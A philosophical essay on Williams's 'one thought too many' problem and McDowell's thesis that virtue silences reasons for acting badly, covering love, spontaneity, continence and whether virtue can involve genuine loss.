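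A Kantian can answer that a limit on what a man will do for his wife is not a limit on how much he loves her. The captain may love her as much as ever while he steers towards the others, and he may never get over it. Most people would not doubt a husband's love because he would refuse to push a stranger off a raft to make room for his wife, and she might be horrified if he did. The answer is less convincing for the ship than for the raft, because it is easier for a wife to accept that her husband would not kill for her than that he would leave her to drown because there were more people on the other side.

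David Velleman tries to prevent the conflict from arising. He thinks that love is a response to a person's value as a rational being, which the stranger also has. He agrees that the husband should save his wife, but Callcut quotes him as saying that the reasons "have nothing essentially to do with love". They include the couple's mutual commitments and dependence. Callcut regards this as close to a refutation of Velleman's theory, because if someone asked the husband why he saved her, his obvious answer would be that he loves her.

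Susan Wolf accepts the conflict and thinks a good lover may side with love. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her collected essays, *The Variety of Values*, describes her 2012 paper on Williams's phrase. Wolf objects to wondering, even "in a cool and reflective moment", when one may prefer the people one loves. She finds that most philosophers see nothing wrong with this, though they agree with Williams about the moment of action. She thinks a husband who works out in his armchair when he may put his wife first has done nothing immoral, but is not an appealing lover. Her ideal lover does not restrict himself to what is morally permissible, and would be unlikely to examine the morality of the drowning case even hypothetically. She presents this as a personal ideal, not a moral one, and wishes it for her children and friends.

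In another essay, Wolf imagines a mother who could hide her criminal son from the police, knowing that an innocent man would go to prison in his place. Wolf finds it "positively reasonable" for her to hesitate to do what morality requires, and thinks that a mother who hides her son may deserve as much admiration as one who doesn't. The reviewer feels the pull of the example but suspects that this pull depends on the mother's selflessness, since she would go to hell for her son. A more selfish mother might hide him because his imprisonment would make her miserable. It is hard to see why the thought of the innocent man would be one too many for her.

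The reviewer also admits to sometimes needing morality's help to do what love demands. People who love their families can still panic. A man may run from an avalanche and leave his wife and children behind, and the thought that he ought to protect them might have stopped him. In another example, a military rescuer has trained for years to save strangers. When the avalanche comes, his wife is fifty metres away and an older, less fit woman is closer. He could reach his wife, but he acts automatically, as he was trained to, and saves the stranger. It would be odd if he never asked afterwards whether he had done the right thing, and the reviewer doubts that asking would make him a worse husband. Wolf can allow for ideals other than hers. But if this man is a good husband, reflecting on what one owes to one's wife and to strangers can't always be a defect in love.

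### Back on dry land

Smyth thinks Williams made two mistakes in presenting the problem: he paid too much attention to what the husband thinks during the rescue, and he wrote as if any attempt to justify saving the wife were wrong. Williams's own theory, that a person's deepest desires give him powerful reasons to act, also justifies the husband. Smyth therefore asks whether, once the wife is safe at home and the stranger's funeral is over, the husband can think about his theory's justification for saving her and recognise it as his own.

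To find out what a Kantian would tell him, Smyth combines the work of Baron and Robert Louden. Baron argues that the rescue is permissible, because a person can consistently will that everyone give special care to their loved ones in an emergency. But a person can also consistently will that everyone be impartial, so the man with the coin does nothing wrong either. A Kantian still has to explain why saving one's wife is good and not merely allowed. Louden's explanation is that people have an indirect duty to form loving relationships. Kant calls a duty indirect if fulfilling it helps a person fulfil other duties, as looking after one's health does. People with no attachments or projects of their own are more likely to fail morally, so they have a duty to acquire some.

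The husband therefore learns that loving his wife is good because it makes him less likely to lie, steal or murder. He didn't have that in mind when he dived in, and he may not think it now. Smyth calls this a failure of integration. A theory is integrated with an activity if the end that justifies the activity, according to the theory, is also one that people have in mind while doing it. A tennis player who runs to the net isn't thinking about theory, but she does want to win, and according to the theory she should go to the net because it helps her win. The husband wants to save his wife for her own sake, not because loving her improves his conduct.

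Herman's distinction between motives doesn't close this gap, because it explains how duty can stay in the background during the rescue but not how the husband should see his marriage when he reflects. The mismatch leaves him with two views of why his wife matters and no argument for letting the Kantian one prevail, though Smyth does not claim that it will make him unhappy. Smyth compares the need for such an argument with Hobbes's demand that a state justify its power by appealing to things its subjects already want, such as safety.

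Smyth does not press the objection against consequentialists, since many of them deny that their standard has to fit into anyone's practical thinking. Kantians can't easily say the same about the moral law, because Kant held that people impose it on themselves. The British philosopher W. D. Ross has less trouble with the objection than either group. He thought that husbands have special obligations to their wives that don't derive from any more basic duty, which is much closer to what the husband already believes.

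A Kantian might object that Smyth relies too heavily on indirect duties. Kant also held that everyone has a duty to make other people's happiness one of their ends. When the husband saves his wife for her own sake, he is pursuing such an end, so his motive and the theory's justification match after all. But the stranger's happiness falls under the same duty, so this reply doesn't explain why it was good to save his wife in particular, which is what the husband wanted to know.

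Another option is to say only that the rescue was permissible and treat love's value as independent of morality. Smyth considers this the most promising option for a Kantian. But the Kantian then can't tell the husband what his marriage is worth when it conflicts with his duties.

Bagnoli (2025), in *The Predicament of Temporality*, is more hopeful about Kant and finds Williams's criticisms of him largely inconclusive. On her reading, Kant thinks that people's interests and relationships grow and fade in ways that threaten the unity of their lives, and that people maintain this unity over time through practical reasoning. So the husband's reflection at home could reconcile his two views. To answer Smyth, though, that reflection would have to give him a view of his marriage that he could keep in mind when he was with his wife.

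### The lifebelt on the rail

The husband might think too little as well as too much. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* quotes Troy Jollimore, who holds in *Love's Vision* (2011) that the husband must find his wife's danger so important that "it simply drives everything else from his mind." Raja Halwani replies that this "sounds terrible". He accepts that the thought of his drowning wife should move the husband, but not that it should silence every other thought. Love may free people from self-absorption, but Halwani sees a danger that they will become just as absorbed in someone else.

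Suppose a lifebelt is hanging on the rail beside the husband. He could throw it to the stranger on his way into the water and lose no more than a second. If he is thinking only of his wife's danger, he won't notice the lifebelt, or won't think of the stranger when he does, and the stranger may drown needlessly.

Halwani is right about this husband, but his objection doesn't count against Williams. Williams complained that the man asked whether he was permitted to save his wife, and a man can throw the lifebelt without asking that question. Even if Velleman's theory of love is wrong, he describes the better husband well. In a passage Callcut quotes, he says the man's love should make him more sensitive to his wife's predicament without making him less sensitive to other people's.

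Jollimore might answer that he meant to exclude only rival claims, so the stranger's danger gives the husband no reason to leave his wife. This would be closer to McDowell's silencing, and the husband could still notice the stranger and throw the lifebelt.

### Margot, who never gave it a thought

During the Second World War, a woman called Margot worked with the Dutch resistance and sheltered strangers fleeing the Nazis. The Gestapo arrested her six times. When the political scientist Kristen Renwick Monroe later asked how she had decided to do it, Margot said, "Honey, I never even thought about it." In *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Arridge (2025) treats such testimony as evidence about how good people act. The thesis argues that spontaneity adds to an act's moral worth, which is the credit an act earns when a person does the right thing and does it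 well.

Acting spontaneously, in Arridge's sense, means acting without first deliberating about what to do. A person who acts this way can still have a reason. Someone who passes the salt when a friend asks has a reason to pass it, but doesn't need to think about whether to do so. Similarly, excellent drivers hear the engine, see the road and change gear without having to think about every manoeuvre as learners do.

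Arridge also argues that even good deliberation is a sign of imperfection, because people deliberate only when they are unsure what to do. If a driver, for example, is right to be unsure, she lacks the skill to respond immediately. If she has the skill but is unsure anyway, she lacks an expert's confidence. Either way she is not fully expert, and Arridge holds that people deserve the most credit for acting as an expert would. He finds no good reason to think that morality differs from driving in this respect.

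Arridge applies this to a version of Fried's case. Aled's partner and a stranger are drowning in a shallow pond. Aled is unsure what to do, weighs saving his partner, saving the stranger and saving neither, and concludes that he ought to save his partner because they are his partner. Bryony, in the same situation, jumps in immediately. When her partner asks why, she gives the same reason. Arridge thinks that Bryony deserves more credit, and that Aled's deliberation was one thought too many. Aled's act may still have one kind of worth that Bryony's lacks, since it displays a commitment to doing what is right as such.

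Most people would probably rather have Bryony than Aled as a partner, but perhaps because of his doubt rather than his deliberation. Aled did not know whether to save his partner, and that would be hurtful even if he had made up his mind in half a second. On Arridge's own account, people deliberate only when they are in doubt, so Aled's deliberation may just be a sign of the doubt.

Some doubts also seem to reflect well on a person. Arridge discusses Charlie Kurth, who thinks anxiety over a hard decision can show that someone appreciates what is at stake, as when she must choose between the needs of refugees and those of her own family. Arridge answers that Margot faced this kind of choice with confidence, and that we should trust a moral exemplar over the intuitions of philosophers. But a reckless person might be just as confident. We trust Margot's confidence because we already think she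 chose well, so we can't use her confidence to work out how a good person should choose.

Monroe pointed out to Margot that her work must have taken a lot of strategic planning. Arridge replies that planning can be spontaneous too, as a parent whose child comes home sad might immediately think of a blanket, then cartoons, then ice cream. That is plausible for an afternoon's planning, but if several years of hiding people can also count as spontaneous, the claim that good people act spontaneously rules out less than it first seemed to.

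Acting without deliberation is also not enough to show that a man loves his wife. The military rescuer in the avalanche acted as quickly as Bryony did, and he saved the stranger. Arridge can accommodate this case, because the thesis requires a fully worthy act to be both spontaneous and responsive to the right reasons. But much then depends on which reasons were the right ones for the rescuer, and we cannot determine that from his speed.

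### Not considering it and not being able to do it

Margot told Monroe that she never thought about what she was doing. She also said of turning someone away, "You couldn't do that." The first claim could be true without the second. Smyth treats the husband's immediate response to his drowning wife as an example of what Williams called practical necessity. It may be one, but only if the husband could not have done anything else, and that doesn't follow from his never having considered anything else.

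Suppose two husbands are on different ships, each about to dive in after his wife without a second thought. Each hears a shout that twenty people are drowning on the other side and that only he can reach them. One stops, looks back at his wife, and runs to the twenty. He was able to abandon her, although it would not have occurred to him if nobody had shouted. The other believes that he ought to go, but finds that he can't leave her. Before the shout, we could not have told the two men apart by their thoughts.

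On Capes's view, perhaps neither husband could have abandoned his wife without someone there to shout and give him a motive. But a man who would gain that ability if someone shouted differs from a man who would still lack it. Frankfurt thinks that love can make an act impossible to will, but a husband can dive in without thinking even if he doesn't love his wife in that way.

A person can also think about an act at length and still be unable to do it. Suppose a third husband has read Fried and taken him too literally. He asks himself whether he may save his wife, decides that a coin toss would be fairer, and finds that he can't toss the coin. His wife could reasonably complain about how long he took, even though he was incapable of leaving her rescue to chance.

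## Does a virtuous person weigh the reasons for acting badly?

John McDowell thinks that when virtue clearly requires an act, a virtuous person does not count anything as a reason against it, even a risk that would normally be an excellent reason. Suppose a husband may drown if he dives into a rough sea to save his wife. He could give that risk some weight but give his wife's danger more. On McDowell's view, if virtue clearly requires the rescue, a virtuous husband would instead notice the risk without counting it as a reason to stay on deck.

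He argued for this in two papers. "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978) replied to Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explains what they disagreed about. Foot pointed out that the rules of chess apply to players whatever they want, but only because they are playing. She thought moral reasons likewise depend on a person's deep concerns and commitments. McDowell replied that seeing a situation properly can be enough to move someone to act, without a separate desire. His other paper explains what seeing it properly involves.

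### From kindness to knowledge

Many philosophers begin with right conduct and then define virtue as a disposition to behave rightly. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with the virtuous person instead. His argument, with kindness as the example, goes roughly like this:

1. When a situation calls for kindness, a kind person reliably acts kindly, and does so because the situation calls for it. A lioness defending her cubs acts on instinct, but a kind person has to notice what the situation requires. This reliable sensitivity is a kind of knowledge, and resembles perception.
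2. The requirement is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation, her act would not show kindness.
3. Her sensitivity therefore fully explains her kind acts. Since a virtue is whatever explains virtuous acts, the virtue is the sensitivity.
4. It follows that nobody can see a situation exactly as a virtuous person sees it and act otherwise. If somebody could, the virtuous person's acts would depend on something besides what she sees.
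5. But akratic people seem to see the same thing and still act badly, and continent people seem to see it and have to struggle.
6. So they don't see quite the same thing. A desire to do otherwise clouds their view.

An opponent can accept the fifth step and reject the third. If an akratic man sees what a kind woman sees and walks away, perhaps virtue consists of seeing clearly and also having the right desires or a strong will. McDowell is aware of this, and presents the sixth step as what we have to say if we want to keep the idea that virtue is knowledge. Socrates kept it by attributing bad conduct to ignorance, with the paradoxical result that nobody does wrong voluntarily. McDowell prefers Aristotle's milder version, in which the akratic man in a way sees what he should do, so he doesn't fail by accident, but his desire blurs his appreciation of it.

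If McDowell is right, the argument explains one kind of "could not". He writes that a clear view of what virtue requires "would necessitate action". On his view, a rival desire can't stop someone who clearly sees the requirement from acting on it, because anyone who has such a desire has not achieved the clear view. This would also help Capes with the case of Ruth, who seemed to have a motive to leave Naomi because she knew every argument for leaving. If those arguments gave her no reason to leave, she could know them all and still have no motive to go.

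### Ten against six

McDowell needs an independent reason to think that virtuous and continent people see things differently. His reason is that the distinction between them would disappear if virtuous people weighed the reasons for acting badly.

McDowell's example is courage. Suppose a soldier is holding a bridge while villagers escape across it. He gives the villagers' safety a weight of 10 as a reason to stay and the danger to himself a weight of 6 as a reason to run, so he stays. But if he gives the danger a weight of 6, McDowell asks, why shouldn't we suppose that he also feels an inclination to run with a strength of 6? He would then be just like a continent soldier, who feels the same inclination and overcomes it. As long as each soldier's inclinations match the weights he gives his reasons, both will stay at the bridge, and courage seems to add nothing to continence.

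McDowell, following Aristotle, holds that the courageous soldier values his life, since a man with nothing to lose needs no courage, but that here and now the danger is no reason for him to leave. Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, quotes the 1978 paper in which McDowell says that a requirement of virtue leaves such considerations "silenced altogether—not overridden". Haug also notes that Aristotle contrasted continence only with temperance, which concerns bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex. Applying the contrast to a soldier under fire therefore extends Aristotle's view.

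McDowell has another argument against weighing, based on the akratic soldier, who judges that he should stay and then runs. According to Vigani, McDowell thinks that if this soldier had weighed the danger in reaching his judgement, it would have no power left to move him. If it still had any force, it should make him doubt his judgement, but he doesn't. So the danger must be affecting him in some way other than as a reason he has already weighed.

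This argument is not very convincing. A woman who compares two flats and sensibly rents the cheaper one may still want the other's balcony months later, without thinking that she chose wrongly. Nor does weighing a reason always produce an inclination. A surgeon deciding whether to amputate gives great weight to the loss of the leg, but once she has decided, she need not feel any urge to put down the saw. McDowell's question about the soldier is a fair challenge to people who think a virtuous person weighs the reasons for acting badly, but it doesn't prove that they can't answer it.

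The philosophers Susan Stark and Anne Margaret Baxley try to answer it. According to Haug, they think virtuous people differ from others simply in having no motive to act badly, whatever they think about the reasons. Haug grants that someone can see value in an option without being drawn to it, but thinks the two are strongly linked in human beings. The surgeon's own leg is not at stake, and if it were, she might find it harder to keep her judgement and her inclinations separate.

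### Where the thesis stops

McDowell limits silencing to clear requirements of virtue, so in the 1978 paper he denies that every moral reason, however weak, silences all other reasons, however strong. Bakhurst gives the example of an accused man whose innocence silences every reason of expediency for convicting him. The moral reason against telling a trivial lie doesn't silence other reasons, and an ordinary practical reason may defeat it. Bakhurst doubts that anyone can say, without arguing in a circle, how important a moral reason must be to silence others, though he isn't sure that this matters.

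It is also unclear whether a requirement silences other moral reasons. Suppose the soldier has promised his daughter that he will come home. Baxley takes McDowell to mean that requirements silence only non-moral considerations, so the promise would still give the soldier a reason to leave the bridge, but that reason would be outweighed. Haug thinks requirements silence weaker moral considerations as well, so the promise would give him no reason to leave. Baxley's reading seems more plausible, but it implies that even a perfectly virtuous soldier sometimes has to weigh moral reasons against each other.

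McDowell claims only that when a question about what to do has a right answer, a virtuous person can tell what it is. He doesn't assume that every such question has one right answer, or that a person can always act satisfactorily. Agamemnon, who had to kill his daughter or desert his men, may not have had a right answer. If neither act was clearly required, McDowell's account doesn't imply that the reasons against either should have been silenced.

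Even where virtue does require something, the virtuous person still perceives the facts on the other side, just as the finder of the hundred-dollar bill knew what the money would buy. Vigani writes that a virtuous person can turn down a second piece of chocolate cake while knowing how good it is. Bakhurst defends McDowell against the complaint that McDowell's virtuous person would have to be blind to the attractions of adultery.

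The soldier must pay attention to the danger, because it helps to determine what courage requires. Dying may be courageous if it protects a village, but it is foolish if it protects only a crate of biscuits. McDowell explains this in two stages. The soldier first considers everything that might matter, including how grave the risk is compared with what he would achieve by facing it, and forms a view of the situation in which one fact stands out, such as that there are villagers on the bridge. He then acts on that fact, and if the risk is not what stands out, he sees it as no reason at all to run.

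A critic might reply that the soldier has just done his weighing at the first stage. The two accounts do seem alike in that a large enough risk would change the result in either, but they differ on what the soldier feels as the danger grows. Suppose the enemy brings up more guns and the danger rises from 6 towards 10. A soldier who weighs his reasons, and whose inclinations match them, will feel a steadily stronger pull to leave, while McDowell's soldier will feel none as long as courage clearly requires him to stay. If the villagers then finish crossing, McDowell's soldier has every reason to run and should do so.

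McDowell thinks such people are rare. Haug quotes his remark, from the 1978 paper, that the best we usually encounter is virtue mixed with some continence. A brave man who once or twice thinks longingly of going home is therefore not a counterexample to the theory, but he is not evidence for it either.

### Why nobody can write the rules down

If virtue is knowledge, what a virtuous person knows might be a set of principles. For example, a woman could know that people should comfort friends in trouble, notice that a friend is in trouble, and infer that she should comfort him. Philosophers call this pattern of reasoning a practical syllogism. It suits those who deny that virtue is a kind of perception, because they can say that the woman perceives only that her friend is in trouble, and that the principle expresses something she wants.

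McDowell thinks no set of principles could do this job. However carefully a thoughtful person drew up the rules, she would eventually come to a case where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because the rules had failed to capture what she thought all along. For instance, a rule to spare people's feelings would mislead her when one man would be upset not to get something that another has a right to. To be genuinely kind, she must also be able to recognise what is fair. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all, and that what we call separate virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity.

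One objection is that a person without rules cannot be consistent and only decides each case as it strikes her. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to add 2 each time, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted the teacher's rule, but it also fitted whatever the pupil had in mind. He could even have said "I'm adding 2 each time" and meant something odd by it.

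McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that our own pupils won't do this, but that we misunderstand why. He thinks our confidence rests on the pupil's sharing our sense of what counts as going on in the same way, while we imagine that the rule works as a mechanism in the pupil's mind and keeps him from going wrong. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who finds it terrifying that human understanding rests on nothing firmer than shared interests, feelings and responses. But if even arithmetic depends on them, the fact that moral judgement does too is no reason to dismiss it as irrational.

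The comparison proves less about ethics than McDowell might like. It shows that a rule can't guarantee its own application, but there could still be a rule. "Add 2" is a good formula even if the pupil misunderstands it. McDowell also admits that mathematics has no hard cases, where competent people still disagree after hearing all the arguments. So his case against moral rules depends mainly on the claim that we keep finding exceptions to them, and the best evidence for that claim is the history of people trying to write such rules.

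Without rules, people have to persuade each other by describing the situation. Bakhurst imagines Harry, who is about to lay off an employee, Anthony. Sukaina tells Harry that this will harm Anthony. If that doesn't move Harry, she may have to remind him that Anthony has dependents, or describe how hard it will be for Anthony to find another job. She is trying to get Harry to see the harm as decisive. McDowell thinks children learn in much the same way. An adult shows them what to do in a few cases and talks about why, and they can then deal with new ones.

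He gives an example of what they learn to see. A man misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. His concern for his friends and his awareness of the trouble are enough to explain his behaviour, but they would explain it equally well if he thought he ought to be somewhere else. To understand his act as virtuous, we also need to know how he thinks a person should live, which affects which fact stands out to him. He notices the party too, but he sees his friend's need to talk as the important fact. The husband who saves his wife may be similar, since he can plainly see the waves and the stranger but her danger stands out to him.

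### No temptation, or no reason?

So far the soldier has differed from his continent comrade in more than one way. In 2005 the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman pointed out that McDowell explains silencing in two ways. According to the first, which Seidman calls motivational silencing, a virtuous person is not tempted to act badly. According to the second, rational silencing, he doesn't believe he has any reason to.

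Seidman thinks McDowell is right about motivational silencing but that rational silencing occurs only in a small class of cases. He traces McDowell's claim about rational silencing to Aristotle's statement that a life of virtue is self-sufficient. If this means that such a life lacks nothing, it may seem that a virtuous person can never have a reason to depart from it. Seidman offers another reading of Aristotle from which this does not follow.

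The soldier's case supports Seidman. A brave man may well feel no temptation to run, at least while he is busy. But if a friend asked him whether there was anything to be said for leaving, he probably couldn't sincerely answer that there was nothing. He would more naturally say that he would be safe, but that he couldn't leave the villagers. Rational silencing is more plausible when an advantage comes only from the wrong itself. If somebody offers a surgeon money to let a patient die, she may well deny that she has even a weak reason to accept. The soldier, by contrast, already had his life and had every reason to protect it before he reached the bridge.

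Someone could have a moral incapacity with only the first kind of silencing. Capes's argument depends on a person's motives, not on whether the person sees any reason to do the act, so the soldier could list the advantages of running and still be unable to run.

But if Seidman is right, McDowell's wider argument faces a problem. McDowell wanted the virtuous soldier and the continent one to differ in what they see. If both recognise the same reasons for and against staying, and only the continent soldier is tempted, they seem to differ in what they want. McDowell could answer that how a situation strikes a person involves more than which reasons he would list if asked. That may be so, but then McDowell has to explain how this further element differs from a desire.

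### Strawberries and a broken leg

McDowell considers whether virtuous people might be moved by something like hunger, a state that anyone can understand without sharing their outlook. He finds it very implausible that all their concerns could be like this. He thinks we must grasp how a kind person sees particular situations before we can understand what she wants.

Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, defends the comparison with hunger. He belongs to the tradition of David Hume, in which people learn how things are through perception and desire moves them to act. He imagines a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries and a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. The hungry person attends to the strawberries and how to buy them, while the kind person attends to the pedestrian and how to call an ambulance. Neither is likely to notice whether birds are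 singing. A slow queue makes the hungry person impatient, just as a phone that is slow to start up annoys the kind person. Vividness strengthens these effects. Strawberries are more tempting when packaging doesn't hide them, and a man's moans are harder to ignore than the silent sight of him moaning behind a window.

People without the desire can see the same things but respond differently. Someone who has just eaten may look at the strawberries and think about evolution, and a callous person may look at the pedestrian and think about robbing him. Sinhababu concludes that desire makes reasons stand out for kind people as much as for hungry ones. McDowell presumably needs desire to explain hunger anyway, so adding a special capacity to explain kindness makes his psychology more complicated than necessary.

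Sinhababu can also agree that nobody could write down all the rules of morality. People want many different things for moral reasons, and these wants often conflict. Rules for what makes food delicious or a person attractive are just as difficult to state. Desires can also make people act consistently without any conception of how to live. For example, people procrastinate in very predictable ways while believing that they shouldn't.

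A strong desire to help could explain why an injured man stands out, but it doesn't by itself explain why rival considerations count for nothing. Sinhababu's explanation is that people leave an option out of their deliberation when they know that they won't take it, whether the obstacle is distance or their own character. He imagines that he would like to go to a party but has to supervise an exam that evening. He could abandon his students if he really wanted to, but he knows that he is too responsible. So he thinks of the party wistfully but doesn't weigh it, just as he wouldn't weigh a party on another continent that he had no time to reach.

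This resembles what Williams said about people who have already concluded "I can't" and plan around it. But Sinhababu's lecturer need not have any incapacity. He knows only that he won't leave his students, but says he could. Sinhababu also thinks silencing can work against morality. Before he gave up meat, he knew that animals suffered for his sausages and thought this was bad, but he did not weigh it against the taste. A longtime smoker may likewise be resigned to the damage to his lungs and not deliberate about it.

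These are convincing examples of people not weighing something, but McDowell was probably not describing the same thing. Suppose an alcoholic has been sober for twenty years and knows that he won't drink at his sister's wedding. On Sinhababu's account, his reasons to drink the champagne are silenced, because he doesn't deliberate about whether to drink it. Yet he may crave it all afternoon. This sort of silencing is compatible with a severe struggle, so it can't be what separates virtue from continence. To explain that difference, Sinhababu would have to appeal to how strong the man's various desires are, and the difference might then be one of degree.

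### What training does to attention

In *Attunement and Reason* (2026), Wu uses attunement, a person's readiness to attend to something, to explain silencing and the contrast between virtuous, continent and akratic people. He thinks that many claims about moral perception are really claims about what people attend to. A person has to attend to a reason to act on it, so someone who is not attuned to other people's needs may see a man in distress and still fail to respond.

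Wu models practical wisdom on medical expertise. Doctors know how health and disease are structured, which makes them ready to pick out what matters in a patient, and he thinks people with practical wisdom are ready to pick out what matters morally in much the same way. Wu's *A Virtue of Attention*, a paper for a seminar at Columbia University, describes how radiologists look at the same X-ray. All of them have the task of finding anything abnormal, but where their eyes linger depends on how much training they have had. People don't plan most of these eye movements and can't report them accurately afterwards.

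Wu also points out that philosophers tend to give the people in their examples all the relevant reasons and then ask how they should reason. In real life, a person walking to work may not notice that someone has collapsed across the street. Training helps explain how Connie could run to the bleeding child without deliberating, and how two people with equally good intentions could differ in how often they help.

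Attention explains less about the soldier at the bridge. He can hardly fail to notice that people are shooting at him, and McDowell says a courageous person does take the danger into account. So silencing can't simply be a failure to notice. On an attention-based explanation, the soldier would have to attend to the danger as something to deal with, perhaps by keeping his head down, but not as a reason to leave. That description seems right, but it doesn't explain why the danger doesn't strike him as a reason to leave, which was McDowell's original question.

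### How the explanations could come apart

All three explanations can account for a kind person who helps at once and a brave one who stays at his post. To choose between the explanations, we need cases in which one of a person's desires, training or self-knowledge changes while the other two stay the same.

Suppose a shell bursts near the bridge and makes the danger much more vivid to the soldier, although he already knew how great it was. Sinhababu should expect a stronger desire to escape, because vividness strengthens desires even when beliefs stay the same. If training explains the soldier's steadiness, the noise may draw his attention, but a well-trained man should soon turn it back to the villagers. McDowell should expect a perfectly courageous soldier to feel no inclination to leave, since he has learned nothing new about what courage requires. Most real soldiers would probably feel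 some inclination to leave, but McDowell can say that they are partly continent, which makes his view hard to refute in this way.

The lecturer with the exam is a better test of Sinhababu's view. Suppose a friend reminds him of several times he let people down, and he is no longer sure he will turn up for the exam. If his reasons for going to the party were silenced only because he knew he wouldn't go, he should now begin to weigh them. On McDowell's view, doubts about his own reliability don't give him a reason to go to the party. He might respond by asking a colleague to make sure he gets to the exam, without considering whether the party would be worth it. People who distrust themselves often take such precautions, so knowing what one will do can't be the only thing that keeps an option out of deliberation.

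A third case separates the effects of desire from those of training. After years of night shifts, a nurse may find that she no longer cares much about her patients. Sinhababu mentions such fatigue among professional caregivers as a sign that kindness may diminish in something like the way hunger does. If desire makes suffering stand out, she should begin to overlook patients in pain, but if training does, she should go on noticing them, much as a bored radiologist might still spot a tumour. Perhaps she would notice the pain as quickly as ever but find it easier to delay helping. In that case training would explain what she notices and desire would explain how much it moves her. McDowell would have to say that she no longer sees her patients' pain quite as a kind nurse does, even if she could describe it just as accurately.

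## Can doing right cost a virtuous person anything?

A soldier who holds a bridge until the villagers have crossed may die there. Most people would say that he lost his life through his courage, but McDowell denies that a virtuous soldier would count this as a loss. In "The Role of Eudaimonia in Aristotle's Ethics" (1980), he writes that no sacrifice that a life of excellence demands can count as "a genuine loss", and that nothing a person would gain by ignoring such a demand can count as "a genuine advantage".

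Vigani explains how this follows from silencing. McDowell defines a harm as something a person has reason to avoid, and she presumes that he means the same by a loss. If courage clearly requires the soldier to stay, the danger gives him no reason to leave. He therefore has no reason to avoid what will happen to him if he stays, so it isn't a loss. Conversely, if he counts his death as a loss when deciding what to do, he sees a reason to leave that courage has not silenced. So anyone who can show that virtuous people suffer genuine losses also has an argument against silencing.

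The claim is easy to accept for the hundred-dollar bill, because the finder never owned the money and is no worse off for returning it. It is much harder to accept for the soldier. Haug notes that McDowell himself finds it paradoxical for someone who values his life to believe that acting well cannot harm him.

### The shopkeeper

Jeffrey Seidman's counterexample, which Vigani quotes, is a shopkeeper facing bankruptcy. He has worked desperately to save the business that supports his family, but only dishonest methods remain, and he won't use them. Seidman asks why the shopkeeper struggled so hard to keep the shop if losing it is no genuine loss to him.

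Seidman finds it hard to believe that the shop stopped mattering when the honest methods ran out, as a defender of McDowell could say. The shopkeeper may well think that cheating would be a worse loss, but "the lesser of two losses is still a loss". Suppose the bank might still lend him money on Monday but refuses on Tuesday. What he has reason to do can change overnight, but it would be odd if the shop went from being worth a great deal to him to being worth nothing in the same time.

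Baxley, in *The price of virtue* (2007), argues more generally that virtue can have a cost and that a wise person recognises it. In one of her examples, as Haug reports it, a loyal son turns down an attractive job to look after his ailing parent. Baxley thinks his career still gives him a reason to take the job, although his parent's need outweighs it, so he may justifiably be pained by what he is giving up.

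McDowell admits that few people reach his ideal, but Baxley objects that it is the wrong one for human beings. She thinks it might suit a god, or a perfectly rational being without feelings or appetites, but people rightly value many things, and these often conflict. Aristotle seems to support her. *Complex Harmony* (Schuster 2020) quotes his remark that the more virtuous and happy a brave man is, "the more pain he will feel at the prospect of death", because his life is so worth living. On this view, being virtuous makes his sacrifice greater.

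### Laying people off

Stohr (2003) argues in *Moral Cacophony* that in some situations a virtuous person will find it painful and difficult to do what is right. She rejects what she calls the harmony thesis, which holds that a virtuous person's feelings agree with her judgement about what to do and that she finds it easy and pleasant to act on that judgement.

*The Harmony Thesis and the Problem of Continence in Contemporary Virtue Ethics* (Schroeder 2016) quotes Stohr's main example, in which the owner of a small company has to lay off some of her employees, whom she has known for years and is fond of. Demand has fallen, she has already cut every other cost, and without layoffs the company will fail and everyone will lose their jobs. She knows that the layoffs are right. On the morning of the layoffs she feels anxious, perhaps too anxious to eat breakfast, and drives to work wishing that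 the people she has chosen would tell her they had found other jobs. Afterwards she worries about how they will pay their mortgages. Stohr thinks that an owner who felt none of this would be callous.

Finding it hard to do the right thing can therefore be a sign of kindness, but it can also be a sign of a fault, as Schroeder shows by comparing the owner with a poor man who is tempted to steal. The poor man might find honesty easier if he had more money, but the owner would find the layoffs easier only if she cared less about her staff.

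Stohr still distinguishes virtue from continence, but on a new basis. A continent person judges correctly what things are worth, but her feelings don't match those judgements as a virtuous person's do. In an example that Schroeder quotes, a woman misses her favourite television programme to help a friend whose car has broken down. She knows that her friend matters more, but she is more annoyed than a missed programme deserves.

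Schroeder objects that this standard is too strict. He imagines someone choosing between writing a novel, worth 10, and joining the Peace Corps, worth 9.9. If she writes the novel and never minds missing the Peace Corps, she seems to fall short of Stohr's standard, but nobody would call her merely continent. Allowing some leeway in how much people should feel wouldn't help much, since she has given up something worth 9.9 without any pain. Perhaps the difference is that the novelist hasn't harmed anyone, whereas the company owner is harming particular people who relied on her. If so, how much a person ought to feel depends on more than the value of what she gives up.

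The company owner is a better counterexample to McDowell's claim that a courageous person has a "sort of serenity" than to his view about silencing. We would not admire serenity in her, but her distress doesn't prove that she sees her employees' hardship as a reason to let the company fail, which would ruin them too.

### Worse off, but with no reason to cheat

Vigani argues that McDowell's claim about loss is less extreme than it sounds. Aristotle distinguished three things people pursue: the noble, the useful and the pleasant. On Vigani's reading, *eudaimonia* (happiness or flourishing) concerns only the noble, and a virtuous person gives this priority. Her life can therefore get worse in other ways without giving her any reason to act differently. McDowell himself says that acting well may lead to a life that is "less desirable along other dimensions".

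The shopkeeper can admit his life is worse without the shop, and he can mourn it. He can be frustrated by the recession, or by a corrupt developer who put him in this position. But he doesn't resent having had to be honest, and he doesn't treat the loss of the shop, or the grief he expects to feel, as a reason to cheat. Vigani takes McDowell to mean only this when he says that the shopkeeper suffers no "genuine loss", and she says she isn't defending his wording.

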